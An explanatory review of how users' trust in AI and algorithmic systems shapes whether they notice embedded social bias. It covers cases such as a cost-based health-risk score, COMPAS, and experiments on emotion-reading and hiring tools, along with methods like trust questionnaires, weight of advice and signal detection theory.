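# How users' trust in machine answers affects the detection of embedded social bias

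## What is embedded social bias, and what does it take to detect it?

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a person, an institution or a machine describes or treats people because of the group they belong to, such as their race, gender or age. Search engines, chatbots and decision tools can all be biased in this way. An image search for "CEO" may return few women, and a hospital's risk score may rank patients of one race too low. The bias is *embedded* when it comes from a system's data, its design or the way people use it. It then appears as a pattern across many outputs, even if it isn't explicit in any single one. Users often miss this pattern, and one popular explanation is that they trust the machine too much. Testing that explanation requires defining "bias", "trust" and "detect" carefully, because each word covers several things that can occur separately.

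### Where the bias comes from

The usual starting point is a framework that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996, which *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarised for designers. Under this framework, a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions are necessary, so a repeated error is not bias unless it leads to an unfair outcome for someone, and a one-off injustice does not count either.

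Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. *Pre-existing bias* starts in society, an organisation or the designer's own attitudes, and can enter a system despite good intentions. *Technical bias* arises in the design work, including when designers try to quantify something human and fuzzy. One example is a computerised punch-card ballot whose layout and long written directions led less educated voters to spoil their votes more often. *Emergent bias* appears only once people use the product. For instance, American educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage children who grew up in a culture that prizes cooperation.

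### A worked example: sick patients with low bills

These origins can mix, as they did in an algorithm that US health systems used in the 2010s to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals wanted to offer places to the patients with the greatest need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, data that outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from one large academic hospital.

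Insurance records include the cost of patients' care but no measure of their need for it. Because sick people usually cost more, the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm used age, sex, diagnoses, medications and bills from the previous year's claims, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

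The bias came from using the cost of care as a stand-in for health need. Care for Black patients in the sample cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to problems in the relationship between Black patients and the health system, including discrimination and low trust. Patients who received less care had lower bills and therefore lower scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

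A little notation shows how the algorithm could look fair all the same. Call the score *R* and the outcome that matters *Y*. A score is *calibrated* across the two groups if the same score goes with the same average outcome:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The equation roughly holds when *Y* is next year's spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it fails at every level of the score when *Y* is illness. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

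In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, a pre-existing bias, unequal access to care, entered through a technical decision about which number to predict. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then applied a technical fix, switching the target to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

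### Why a single answer rarely gives it away

If a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a user can find the error by checking an atlas. But suppose a Black patient's score falls just under the cut-off because her medical bills were low last year and the algorithm predicts that they will be low again. The prediction proves correct, so a doctor who checks her file finds no mistake. The unfairness appears only when her file is compared with those of White patients who have the same score but are less ill. More accurate predictions would not have removed this bias. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

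Some biased outputs can be recognised from a single example, as when a Google photo application labelled Black people as "gorillas" in 2015. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes that case along with a less visible bias in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that such models make racist associations from a writer's African American dialect even when nobody mentions race, and that training on human feedback obscured the racism without removing it. If that is right, developers can remove the outputs a user would immediately object to and still leave a pattern that can be detected only by comparing many answers.

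### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a user's attitude that they can depend on a system, while *reliance* is whether they follow its output. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the psychology and complain that researchers use the same word for both, although the two don't always match. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it. In a cross-cultural study that the review describes, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the AI's advice as on a human's.

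Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people treat AI systems as having good or bad intentions. That attitude is what matters for explaining what users miss. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, and cannot trust it, and they may be right about what the word "trust" ought to mean.

*Over-trust* is trust greater than the system's quality warrants. Its behavioural form is *over-reliance*, which means following output that is wrong or biased. Everett and colleagues separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere, and either can be warranted without the other. Performance also depends on the task. A hospital accountant who trusted the risk score to forecast spending was about right to do so, but a nurse who trusted the same score to find the sickest patients over-trusted it.

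### Noticing, judging, acting

Detection has three steps: *noticing* a disparity, *judging* that it is unfair bias, and *acting* on it by correcting, rejecting or reporting the output. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

A teacher has a chatbot draft thirty end-of-year reports, and the drafts tend to call the boys "gifted" and the girls "hard-working". If she reads a few each evening, each report sounds like the child it describes, and she doesn't notice the pattern. If she reads all thirty in one sitting and sees the difference, she may still conclude that the girls in this class really do work harder, and leave the wording as it is. Or she may decide that the wording is unfair but send the reports anyway because they are due that afternoon.

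The parents receive the same thirty reports in each case. A researcher who counted only corrections would score the three failures alike, even though seeing the drafts side by side would have prevented the first failure but not the last. Counting corrections can also overstate detection, because a teacher who rewrites every draft out of dislike for the chatbot's style removes the bias without having detected it.

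### Detection presupposes a standard

Judging a disparity is the difficult step, because informed people disagree about which disparities are unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the modern argument to COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. It was also true that a Black and a White defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so by that measure the tool treated the groups equally.

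A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a tool labels people high-risk or low-risk, and the labels mean the same thing in two groups, so that 60% of people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk reoffend in each. Each group has 100 people, of whom 50 reoffend in Group A and 30 in Group B. The tool must then label 75 people high-risk in A and 25 in B. Among people who do not reoffend, 30 of 50 in A are labelled high-risk, compared with 10 of 70 in B. Soon after the ProPublica article, computer scientists proved that this conflict is general. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, no imperfect tool can equalise both the meaning of its scores and its error rates, except in very unusual cases.

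Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe four other popular standards, including "fairness through unawareness", which requires only that developers leave out data such as race. The health-care algorithm passed that test. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reject another common test, that a tool should recommend a treatment at equal rates for every group. They use the example of lung cancer screening, which is usually advised for people whose estimated risk exceeds 2%. In their trial data, 74% of Black participants, 62% of White participants and 35% of Asian participants exceed that threshold. Bringing every group to 62% would mean refusing scans to some Black people who stand to benefit, and scanning Asian people whose risk is too low to justify the scan. The researchers therefore don't consider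 the unequal rates a sign of bias. They do agree that the health-care algorithm was biased, because the number its developer chose to predict, health spending, mismeasured need.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the algorithm's developer, Optum, reproduced the researchers' results but still called their conclusion "misleading", arguing that the cost model was only one input and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. Optum had therefore noticed the disparity but disputed the researchers' judgement of it. New York's regulators sided with the researchers and told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a second report in the database.

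An experiment on "bias detection" relies on a standard for what counts as bias, even if the experimenters don't state it. A participant who flags nothing may have missed the disparity, or may have seen it and considered it fair.

### The claim about trust, and its rivals

The causal claim is that, other things equal, trusting a system more makes a user catch less of its bias. Trust could do this at any step. A trusting user may check less and so notice less. They may take a disparity for a fact about the world, especially if they believe machines are more impartial than people. Or they may see the unfairness and defer to the system anyway.

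Users who simply weren't paying attention would also fail to mention the bias. The teacher with a five o'clock deadline could miss it in her chatbot's answer even if she didn't trust the chatbot. Trust and inattention are also hard to separate, since Everett and colleagues report that people trust AI more readily when a demanding task uses up their mental resources.

Users may also have too little information to detect bias. Someone who sees one output at a time, or does not know how the system works, cannot find the pattern however suspicious they are. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians in the health-spending case may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. Other users share the bias, so an output that matches what they already believe about a group does not look odd to them. People are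 also less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it, according to research that Everett and colleagues cite.

Knowing that people failed to correct a bias reveals little about why they failed, as the health-care study shows. Optum had named doctors' expertise as the safeguard. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the paper's own test (P = 0.83) the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%, so the doctors corrected little or nothing. They may have trusted the score. They were also busy, they considered patients one by one, and some may have shared the assumptions that kept Black patients' bills low in the first place. The study's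 enrolment data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Telling these two explanations apart requires changing one factor while keeping the rest fixed. If users miss the bias because they lack information, those who trust the machine should notice it as soon as they see the right comparison. If users miss it because they agree with it, the same people should also miss it in the same output when they think a human wrote it. Causation may also run from detection to trust. People quickly lose trust in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, so distrustful users who report more bias in a survey may have noticed the bias first and lost their trust afterwards.

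## How do researchers measure over-trust and missed bias?

Over-trust and missed bias are both hard to measure. To identify over-trust, researchers have to know how good the system is as well as how much the user trusts it. When a user reads a skewed set of answers and says nothing, there is no record of why. Researchers can use questionnaires, observe whether people take a machine's advice, or run experiments that change the label on an answer or plant a known bias in it. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, helps them separate users' ability to see bias from their readiness to call it bias.

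### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to ask people how much they trust a system. The most popular questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Participants rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and the researcher combines the ratings into one score.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scale works for modern AI. They had 270 Americans read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that chooses phone plans or an app that diagnoses illness. The system performed well in some versions and badly in others, and readers gave much higher scores to the systems that performed well. In a second study, another 270 people gave much higher scores to systems that acted with integrity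 than to systems that didn't.

The scale's total score falls both when a system seems incompetent and when it seems dishonest, which is a problem for anyone studying bias. Everett and colleagues point out that its 12 statements mix "The system is reliable" with "The system has integrity". A person who finds a hiring tool reliable but unfair could therefore get the same score as a person who finds it fair but unreliable. Some other scales measure these beliefs separately. One of them, with 30 statements, has a subscale for "unbiasedness", but the sample statement Everett and colleagues print, that the system "was designed to be responsible", doesn't directly address whether it treats women and men alike.

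A high trust score indicates over-trust only if the system doesn't deserve that much trust. McGrath and colleagues could check that trust followed quality because they had set the system's quality in the stories they wrote. A survey that asks people how much they trust AI in general has no known level of quality to compare the answers with.

Another questionnaire measures a possible cause of over-trust, the *machine heuristic*, which is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective, accurate and impartial than people. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) defines the concept and develops a scale for it with two kinds of items. Seven statements *reflect* the belief, so a person who holds it strongly should tend to agree with all of them. Six groups of descriptions (expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex) help to *form* the belief, and a person can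 agree with some of these without agreeing with the others.

The seven statements measure how strong the shortcut is, while the descriptions give some idea of what it consists of. The content matters for social bias because a user who admires machines for their efficiency has less reason to excuse an unfair answer than a user who thinks machines are fair. Users may also apply a negative shortcut. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a study of online content moderation, contrasts the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people with a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. A researcher who measures only the positive belief can't distinguish users who are indifferent to machines from users who are hostile to them.

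All questionnaires share the weakness that people don't always act on what they say. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. But participants only rated those intentions, through statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", and had no actual recommendation to follow. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared participants' ratings with their actions. Participants found an AI adviser's advice more convincing than a human's (5.01 against 3.45 on average) and its information more reliable (4.59 against 3.21), but neither adviser changed their choices when those choices carried a reward.

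### Watching what people do with advice

To measure trust through behaviour, most experiments use a *judge-advisor* set-up, in which the participant answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used some version of this sequence. Researchers have also tried the economists' "trust game", in which a player sends money to a partner and hopes to get some back. Everett and colleagues note that the game transfers poorly because an AI partner is unlikely to value money as a person does.

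The crudest measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of final answers that match the machine's. It counts people who had the same answer all along as having followed the machine's advice. The *switch fraction* excludes these cases by measuring how often people who initially disagreed with the machine changed to its answer. Neither measures whether following the machine was a mistake.

Relying on a system is justified when it is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person and was right, the person took its advice in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person rejected its advice in 80%. Correct disagreements made up 21% of all cases and mistaken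 ones 13%. Overall, people switched in about 29% of disagreements, and nearly three-quarters of the switches were improvements. The 29% is therefore not a measure of gullibility, since people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The usual formula is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

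Suppose a manager plans to offer a newly hired woman £40,000. A pay tool trained on data from years when the company underpaid women recommends £34,000, and the manager settles on £37,000. The weight of advice is (37,000 − 40,000) / (34,000 − 40,000) = 0.5, so the manager moved halfway to the tool's recommendation. A value of 0 would mean the manager kept the original figure, and a value of 1 would mean the manager adopted the tool's.

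According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, moving halfway toward advice is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. By that standard, the manager appears sensible, even though the compromise costs the employee £3,000 a year. The formula doesn't include whether the advice was fair, so researchers have to establish that separately.

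*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the pay tool had suggested £39,900 and the manager had cut her offer by £500 to £39,500, the weight of advice would be 5. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes an alternative that divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This keeps the result between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. A manager who reacted to the £34,000 recommendation by raising the offer to £41,000 would score 0.125, as if she had moved slightly towards the recommendation.

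A worse problem for the study of bias is that the standard measures of reliance omit users whose own prejudice matches the machine's. If a manager would have offered the woman £34,000 anyway, the first estimate equals the advice, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and the researcher has no value to record. The switch fraction also leaves such people out, because it counts only disagreements. These users accept the biased advice without relying on the machine at all, and a researcher can find them only by looking at their first answers.

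The judge-advisor method also suits systems that give a single answer better than chatbots that draft text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that much of the research concerns systems that predict a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. A teacher who asks a chatbot to draft thirty school reports doesn't write her own versions first, and she may keep half of each draft. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have hardly explored how to measure reliance on this kind of output. Committing to an answer in advance may also make people stick to it, so laboratory figures may understate how much people rely on chatbots at home.

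### Changing only the label

People who follow a biased pay tool might have followed the same figure from a colleague, in which case trust in machines doesn't explain their choice. Source-label experiments test this by holding the content fixed and changing its stated source. A researcher might give every participant the same job references, telling half that a personnel officer wrote them and half that an AI did. Because the labels are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so if they object at clearly different rates, the label is the likely reason. Bigman and colleagues used this logic to compare outrage at discrimination by an algorithm and by a person.

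A label can trigger several beliefs at once, which complicates measurement. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, showed 480 people fact-checks from a human, an AI or both. As expected, the AI label evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human label. But people thought the AI's fact-checks were of lower quality and felt more negative about them, presumably because the label also evoked an unfavorable belief. When an experiment finds no difference between labels, two opposing effects may therefore have cancelled out.

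Researchers often try to address this by measuring the belief as well as changing the label. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so with 291 American adults and found that trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive machine heuristic. This evidence is useful but weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could randomly assign only the fact-checker, not the belief. People who readily think of machines as accurate may also like technology more or know less about its failures.

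The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. People who object less to an AI's references than to a junior clerk's may still object more to them than to a professor's. Experimenters also need to show fair references under both labels. If they show only biased ones, they can't tell whether the AI label makes people overlook bias or just complain less about everything.

### Planting a bias

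Label experiments change what people believe about the source. To measure how a biased system affects people's decisions, researchers have to control the system's bias. In the fullest version of this design, participants first judge some cases alone to give a baseline for their own bias. They then judge similar cases with help from a system skewed by a known amount, and finally judge more cases alone.

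Suppose participants score job applications out of 100, written so that the men and women are equally qualified. At baseline, participants give men 2 points more on average. A system then recommends 10 points more for men, and the gap in participants' own scores grows to 8. Once they stop using the system, the gap is 5. In a comparison group that uses an even-handed system, the gap rises from 2 to 3 and stays there, perhaps because tired people fall back on stereotypes. After subtracting that 1-point rise, researchers would conclude that the biased system widened the gap by 5 points while people used it, and that 2 of those points remained afterwards.

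The researcher would have attributed all 8 points to the machine without the baseline. The last stage was needed to tell whether participants had only copied the system or had also picked up its bias. Experiments on résumé screening and first impressions have planted bias in a similar way.

Not every planted-bias study uses all of these stages or measures. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had participants make parole decisions with an AI whose level of bias varied. It covered every combination of its variables so that no particular mix of prisoners could skew the results. It measured over-reliance as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. This measure is risky, as the pay example showed, because a participant who would have refused parole to a Black prisoner anyway will agree with a biased recommendation to refuse it.

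Even a complete design doesn't show whether participants noticed the bias in the recommendations. The experimenter also chooses how large the bias is, and a 10-point bonus for men is fairly easy to spot. Researchers had to compare thousands of patients' records to find the bias in the health-care algorithm, and we can infer little about how often people would notice a bias like that from how often they notice an obvious one. Participants are also often unlike real users. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments relied on novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

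### Seeing bias and calling it bias

Suppose a researcher shows participants a mix of biased and fair answers and asks whether each one is biased. When a participant calls an answer biased, it is a *hit* if the answer is biased and a *false alarm* if it is fair. Researchers can then use signal detection theory to convert the rates of hits and false alarms into two more informative numbers.

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the participant an impression of bias that varies in strength. These impressions form one bell curve for fair answers and another, centered at a higher strength, for biased answers. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The participant says "biased" whenever the impression passes a *threshold*, and c is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive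 c means the participant is reluctant to call answers biased, while a negative c means they do so readily.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In an invented source-label experiment, participants catch 70% of the biased answers and wrongly flag 20% of the fair ones when they think a person wrote them. Since z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842, d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. When they think an AI wrote the same answers, they catch 50% and wrongly flag 9%. The z-values are then 0 and −1.341, so d′ is nearly unchanged at 1.34, but c rises to 0.67. The last row of the table shows another way the AI label might have reduced the hits.

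| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| AI label, higher threshold | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| AI label, lower sensitivity | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.16 |

In the second row, the AI label makes people miss another 20 of every 100 biased answers, but they still tell biased answers from fair ones almost as well as before. They have become less ready to call anything biased. A researcher who counted only hits might conclude that trust had made them less able to see bias. That ability declines only in the third row, even though people catch more biased answers there than in the second.

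d′ corresponds only loosely to noticing, and c only loosely to judging. If the AI label made every answer look slightly fairer, c would rise as it does in the second row, even though nobody had consciously raised their standard. It would also rise if participants privately thought an answer was biased but felt awkward saying so. Asking separately for a private opinion and a formal complaint would help researchers detect this reluctance.

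Thresholds do shift in real experiments. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone and others received AI advice, which was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who had tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, had roughly the same threshold as those working alone. Comparing only accuracy would have missed this change in threshold, which is the "hidden bias" of the title. The term does not refer to race or gender here.

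Unlike a word puzzle, a question of fairness often has no right answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection to study how people spot unfair outputs, and they stress that the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. If a participant judges COMPAS scores by a different standard, the researcher may record false alarms and a lower d′ even though the participant saw the disparity. The same problem arises in law, where *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the company that builds a system, the organisation that uses it and the courts may each apply a different test of discrimination. This makes it hard to establish that a human overseer deferred too much to the machine.

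The meaning of c also depends on what a study counts as a hit. Berger and colleagues apply the same formulas to advice and count following correct advice as a hit. A positive c in their study therefore means reluctance to follow the machine's advice, while in the example above it means reluctance to criticise the machine. Two studies could report the same positive c for users with opposite attitudes.

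If a participant catches all ten biased answers, the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. To avoid this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of biased answers, which makes the rate 10.5/11, or about 95%. The researcher makes the same adjustment to the false alarms.

The same work gives a formula for the best threshold, meaning the strength of evidence at which a user should start to object. Strength here is how many times more likely a biased answer is to produce the evidence than a fair one. The formula was written for factual errors but also works for bias, and it helps determine when trust is excessive.

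best ratio = (share fair / share biased) × (value of passing a fair answer + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If judging a fair answer correctly matters as much as judging a biased one correctly, the best ratio is the number of fair answers for each biased one. In the invented experiment, participants' threshold for objecting was a ratio of about 1.2 when answers were labeled as a human's and 2.5 when they were labeled as an AI's (the ratio equals *e* raised to the power c × d′). Those thresholds would be ideal if about 45% of the human's answers and about 29% of the AI's were biased.

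The participants behaved as if they believed machines are biased less often than people. That belief was wrong in the experiment, because the researcher had put the same answers under both labels. A higher threshold for calling a machine's answer biased might be reasonable outside the experiment, if the system is fairer than people. It would be too high if the system were just as biased, or if missing a case did far more harm than a false accusation.

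### How asking changes the answer

In a signal detection experiment, participants have to say after every answer whether it is biased, but nobody asks a teacher with thirty school reports to do that. Participants with a good d′ can recognise bias when told to look for it, but they may still notice very little in ordinary use. Asking the question can even create apparent detections, because participants who have to say whether some references are unfair to women may guess what the experimenter is after and say yes. Including fair references helps to expose this, because people who are guessing will call those unfair too.

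Researchers usually measure trust at the end of a task because, as McGrath and colleagues warn, answering a 12-statement questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence it. McGrath and colleagues offer a three-statement version for studies that need repeated measurements. By the end of a task, however, participants who spotted the bias may have lost trust in the AI because of it. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but a statement like "The system is deceptive" could make participants suspicious before they start. Researchers could reduce that risk by asking about trust several days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

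To measure missed bias, a researcher can start with vague questions and move to specific ones. The teacher would first edit the reports as she pleased. The researcher would then ask whether anything about them had struck her, and only afterwards lay the boys' and girls' reports side by side and ask whether the difference was fair. The direct question has to come last because, once she has heard it, she can no longer show what she would have noticed without it.

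## Who notices bias in a machine, and who misses it?

An AI system learns from examples, called *training data*, and skewed examples can skew its output. Users could in principle spot the problem early by looking at the examples. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether ordinary people do this and found that most don't. What people noticed depended on whether they saw the system make mistakes, and sometimes on whether the bias insulted their own group. It is less clear that trust in the machine had much effect on what they noticed.

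### Happy white faces and sad Black faces

The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype AI that reads emotions from photographs of faces. They tested them on 769 people in three online experiments, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Different participants saw different versions, so they couldn't compare a skewed set of photographs with a balanced one.

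In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A system that learned from these photographs could treat race as a clue to mood. In the second experiment, a race was missing, so that a participant might see only white faces under both "happy" and "sad". White people made up most of the sample in both. For the third experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of photographs:

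- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- faces in which race and mood were unrelated

The researchers then asked participants whether the AI system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most reported no bias. Participants perceived bias when they saw the system perform worse for one group, for instance by reading white faces correctly and misreading Black ones. They based their opinion on those mistakes and ignored the photographs that had caused the mistakes.

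Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than white participants to say the system was biased, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Sundar told Penn State that he was surprised people had missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

### Trust, inattention or not knowing that data matter

Sundar's explanation is that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". The experiments varied the photographs and the system's performance, but they didn't test this explanation directly, because there was no comparison group that saw the same photographs and believed a person had learned from them. If participants had firmly believed that the machine was neutral, they should also have excused its mistakes, but they didn't. They may have had a weaker trust in the system, assuming it was fair until they saw it fail.

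Inattention would produce the same results. Someone looking at photographs sorted by mood is likely to look at the moods, and nothing in a row of white faces draws attention to who is missing. A smiling Black man whom the system labels "sad" is much harder to overlook.

Participants may also have noticed the pattern without knowing that it mattered. To conclude from the photographs alone that the system was unfair, they had to see that race and mood were correlated, know that an AI learns from such patterns, and work out that it would then misread new faces. A person who noticed only the correlation would reasonably give the same answer as someone who had noticed nothing, that the system treated everyone equally.

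People seem to understand that training data matter when something points it out. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, participants expected a system to be fairer and trusted it more when they saw cues that its training data or the people who labelled them were racially diverse. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, found that accurate labels made people trust a similar system more, but not once it showed racial bias.

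Black participants objected mainly when the photographs repeated an insult to their own group. Knowing more about machine learning or trusting AI less would not alone explain this, because either should have led them to object to the all-white photographs too. They may have spotted the insult faster because they had met it before, or they may have been less willing to think it innocent.

The researchers could help separate these explanations by asking participants to describe the photographs and then to say what a system would learn from them. To test the role of trust, they could tell half the participants that the photographs were for training human staff.

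### When the results themselves are skewed

The emotion reader's mistakes were easy to see because each face showed whether the answer was right. Mistakes in hiring are harder to see, since applicants have no correct score to compare with the machine's. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, had 260 German speakers use a simulated hiring algorithm to help fill two jobs. For each job, they saw eight applicants with photographs, names, qualifications and scores, and could change any score. They then saw two finalists. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never chose one as a finalist.

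Afterwards the researchers asked outright whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had used the biased version, 54 said yes, or about 42%. But 15 of the 130 who had used the fair version also said yes, or about 12%. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.7. As a group, then, the participants had some ability to tell the biased algorithm from the fair one, and a marked reluctance to call either of them biased. (Each person answered only once, so the figures can't describe individuals.)

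People who used the biased version changed the scores more than those who used the fair one. But among users of the biased version, those who made larger changes were no more likely to report bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants corrected scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern, and that others saw the unequal treatment but didn't consider it bias. Dissatisfaction with the finalists was a better sign of detection. In the round for a manager's job, 52% of those dissatisfied with the finalists reported bias, compared with 23% of those who were satisfied.

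The study also tested whether users overlook bias that they share. Participants who agreed more with statements such as "Turkish People should not push themselves where they are not wanted" reported bias less often. But this analysis included all 260 participants, half of whom had used the fair algorithm and had no bias to report. Hostile participants may therefore have been unwilling to accuse any algorithm of favouring Germans, whether or not it did. The link was also weak. A model based on these attitudes correctly predicted whether 73.5% of participants reported bias, the same percentage as predicting that nobody did.

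People can miss bias even when they are shown an algorithm's error rates. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 594 people to imagine that an algorithm would decide their bank loan application. They saw how often the algorithm mistakenly gave loans to people who couldn't repay them. In one version, the rate was 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women, so the algorithm was more lenient with men. Only 47.2% of participants said it favoured men, and 28.9% said it favoured women. Some probably read the higher error rate as a disadvantage.

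When the rates for men and women were almost identical, only 30.3% recognised that the algorithm treated them equally, while 29.4% said it favoured men. Many of the correct answers in the biased version may therefore have come from people who expected an algorithm to favour men and would have said so whatever the rates were.

### Whose group loses

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, told participants about the unequal result, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. The 604 American participants, 442 of them White and 162 people of colour, each thought of a friend of another race who matched them in gender, age, education and economic status. They then read nine scenarios in which both friends used the same automated system and one did worse, such as a banking site charging one of them more interest or a job site recommending lower-paid work. Half the participants,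 chosen at random, read that they did worse, and the other half read that their friend did.

White participants objected less to bias when they lost, the opposite of what we would expect if people objected out of self-interest. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7. "Questioning" combines agreement that the outcome was problematic with agreement that it was questionable.

| Participants | Who lost out | Questioning | Trust in the system |
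|---|---|---|---|
| White | The participant | 4.69 | 2.84 |
| White | The friend | 5.37 | 2.57 |
| People of colour | The participant | 5.36 | 2.49 |
| People of colour | The friend | 4.89 | 2.89 |

White participants questioned the outcome most when it hurt their friend, who was always a person of colour. Participants of colour questioned it most when it hurt them; 58% of their friends were White, and the rest belonged to another minority. So both groups questioned the outcome more when the person it hurt belonged to a group that often faces discrimination.

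A single unequal result is weak evidence of bias, so participants seem to have relied on what they knew about society as well. White participants thought such a system was less likely to disadvantage them in everyday life (3.50) than to disadvantage their friend (4.32). This knowledge helps people recognise familiar kinds of discrimination, but it could also lead them to miss new kinds or to see familiar ones where they are absent.

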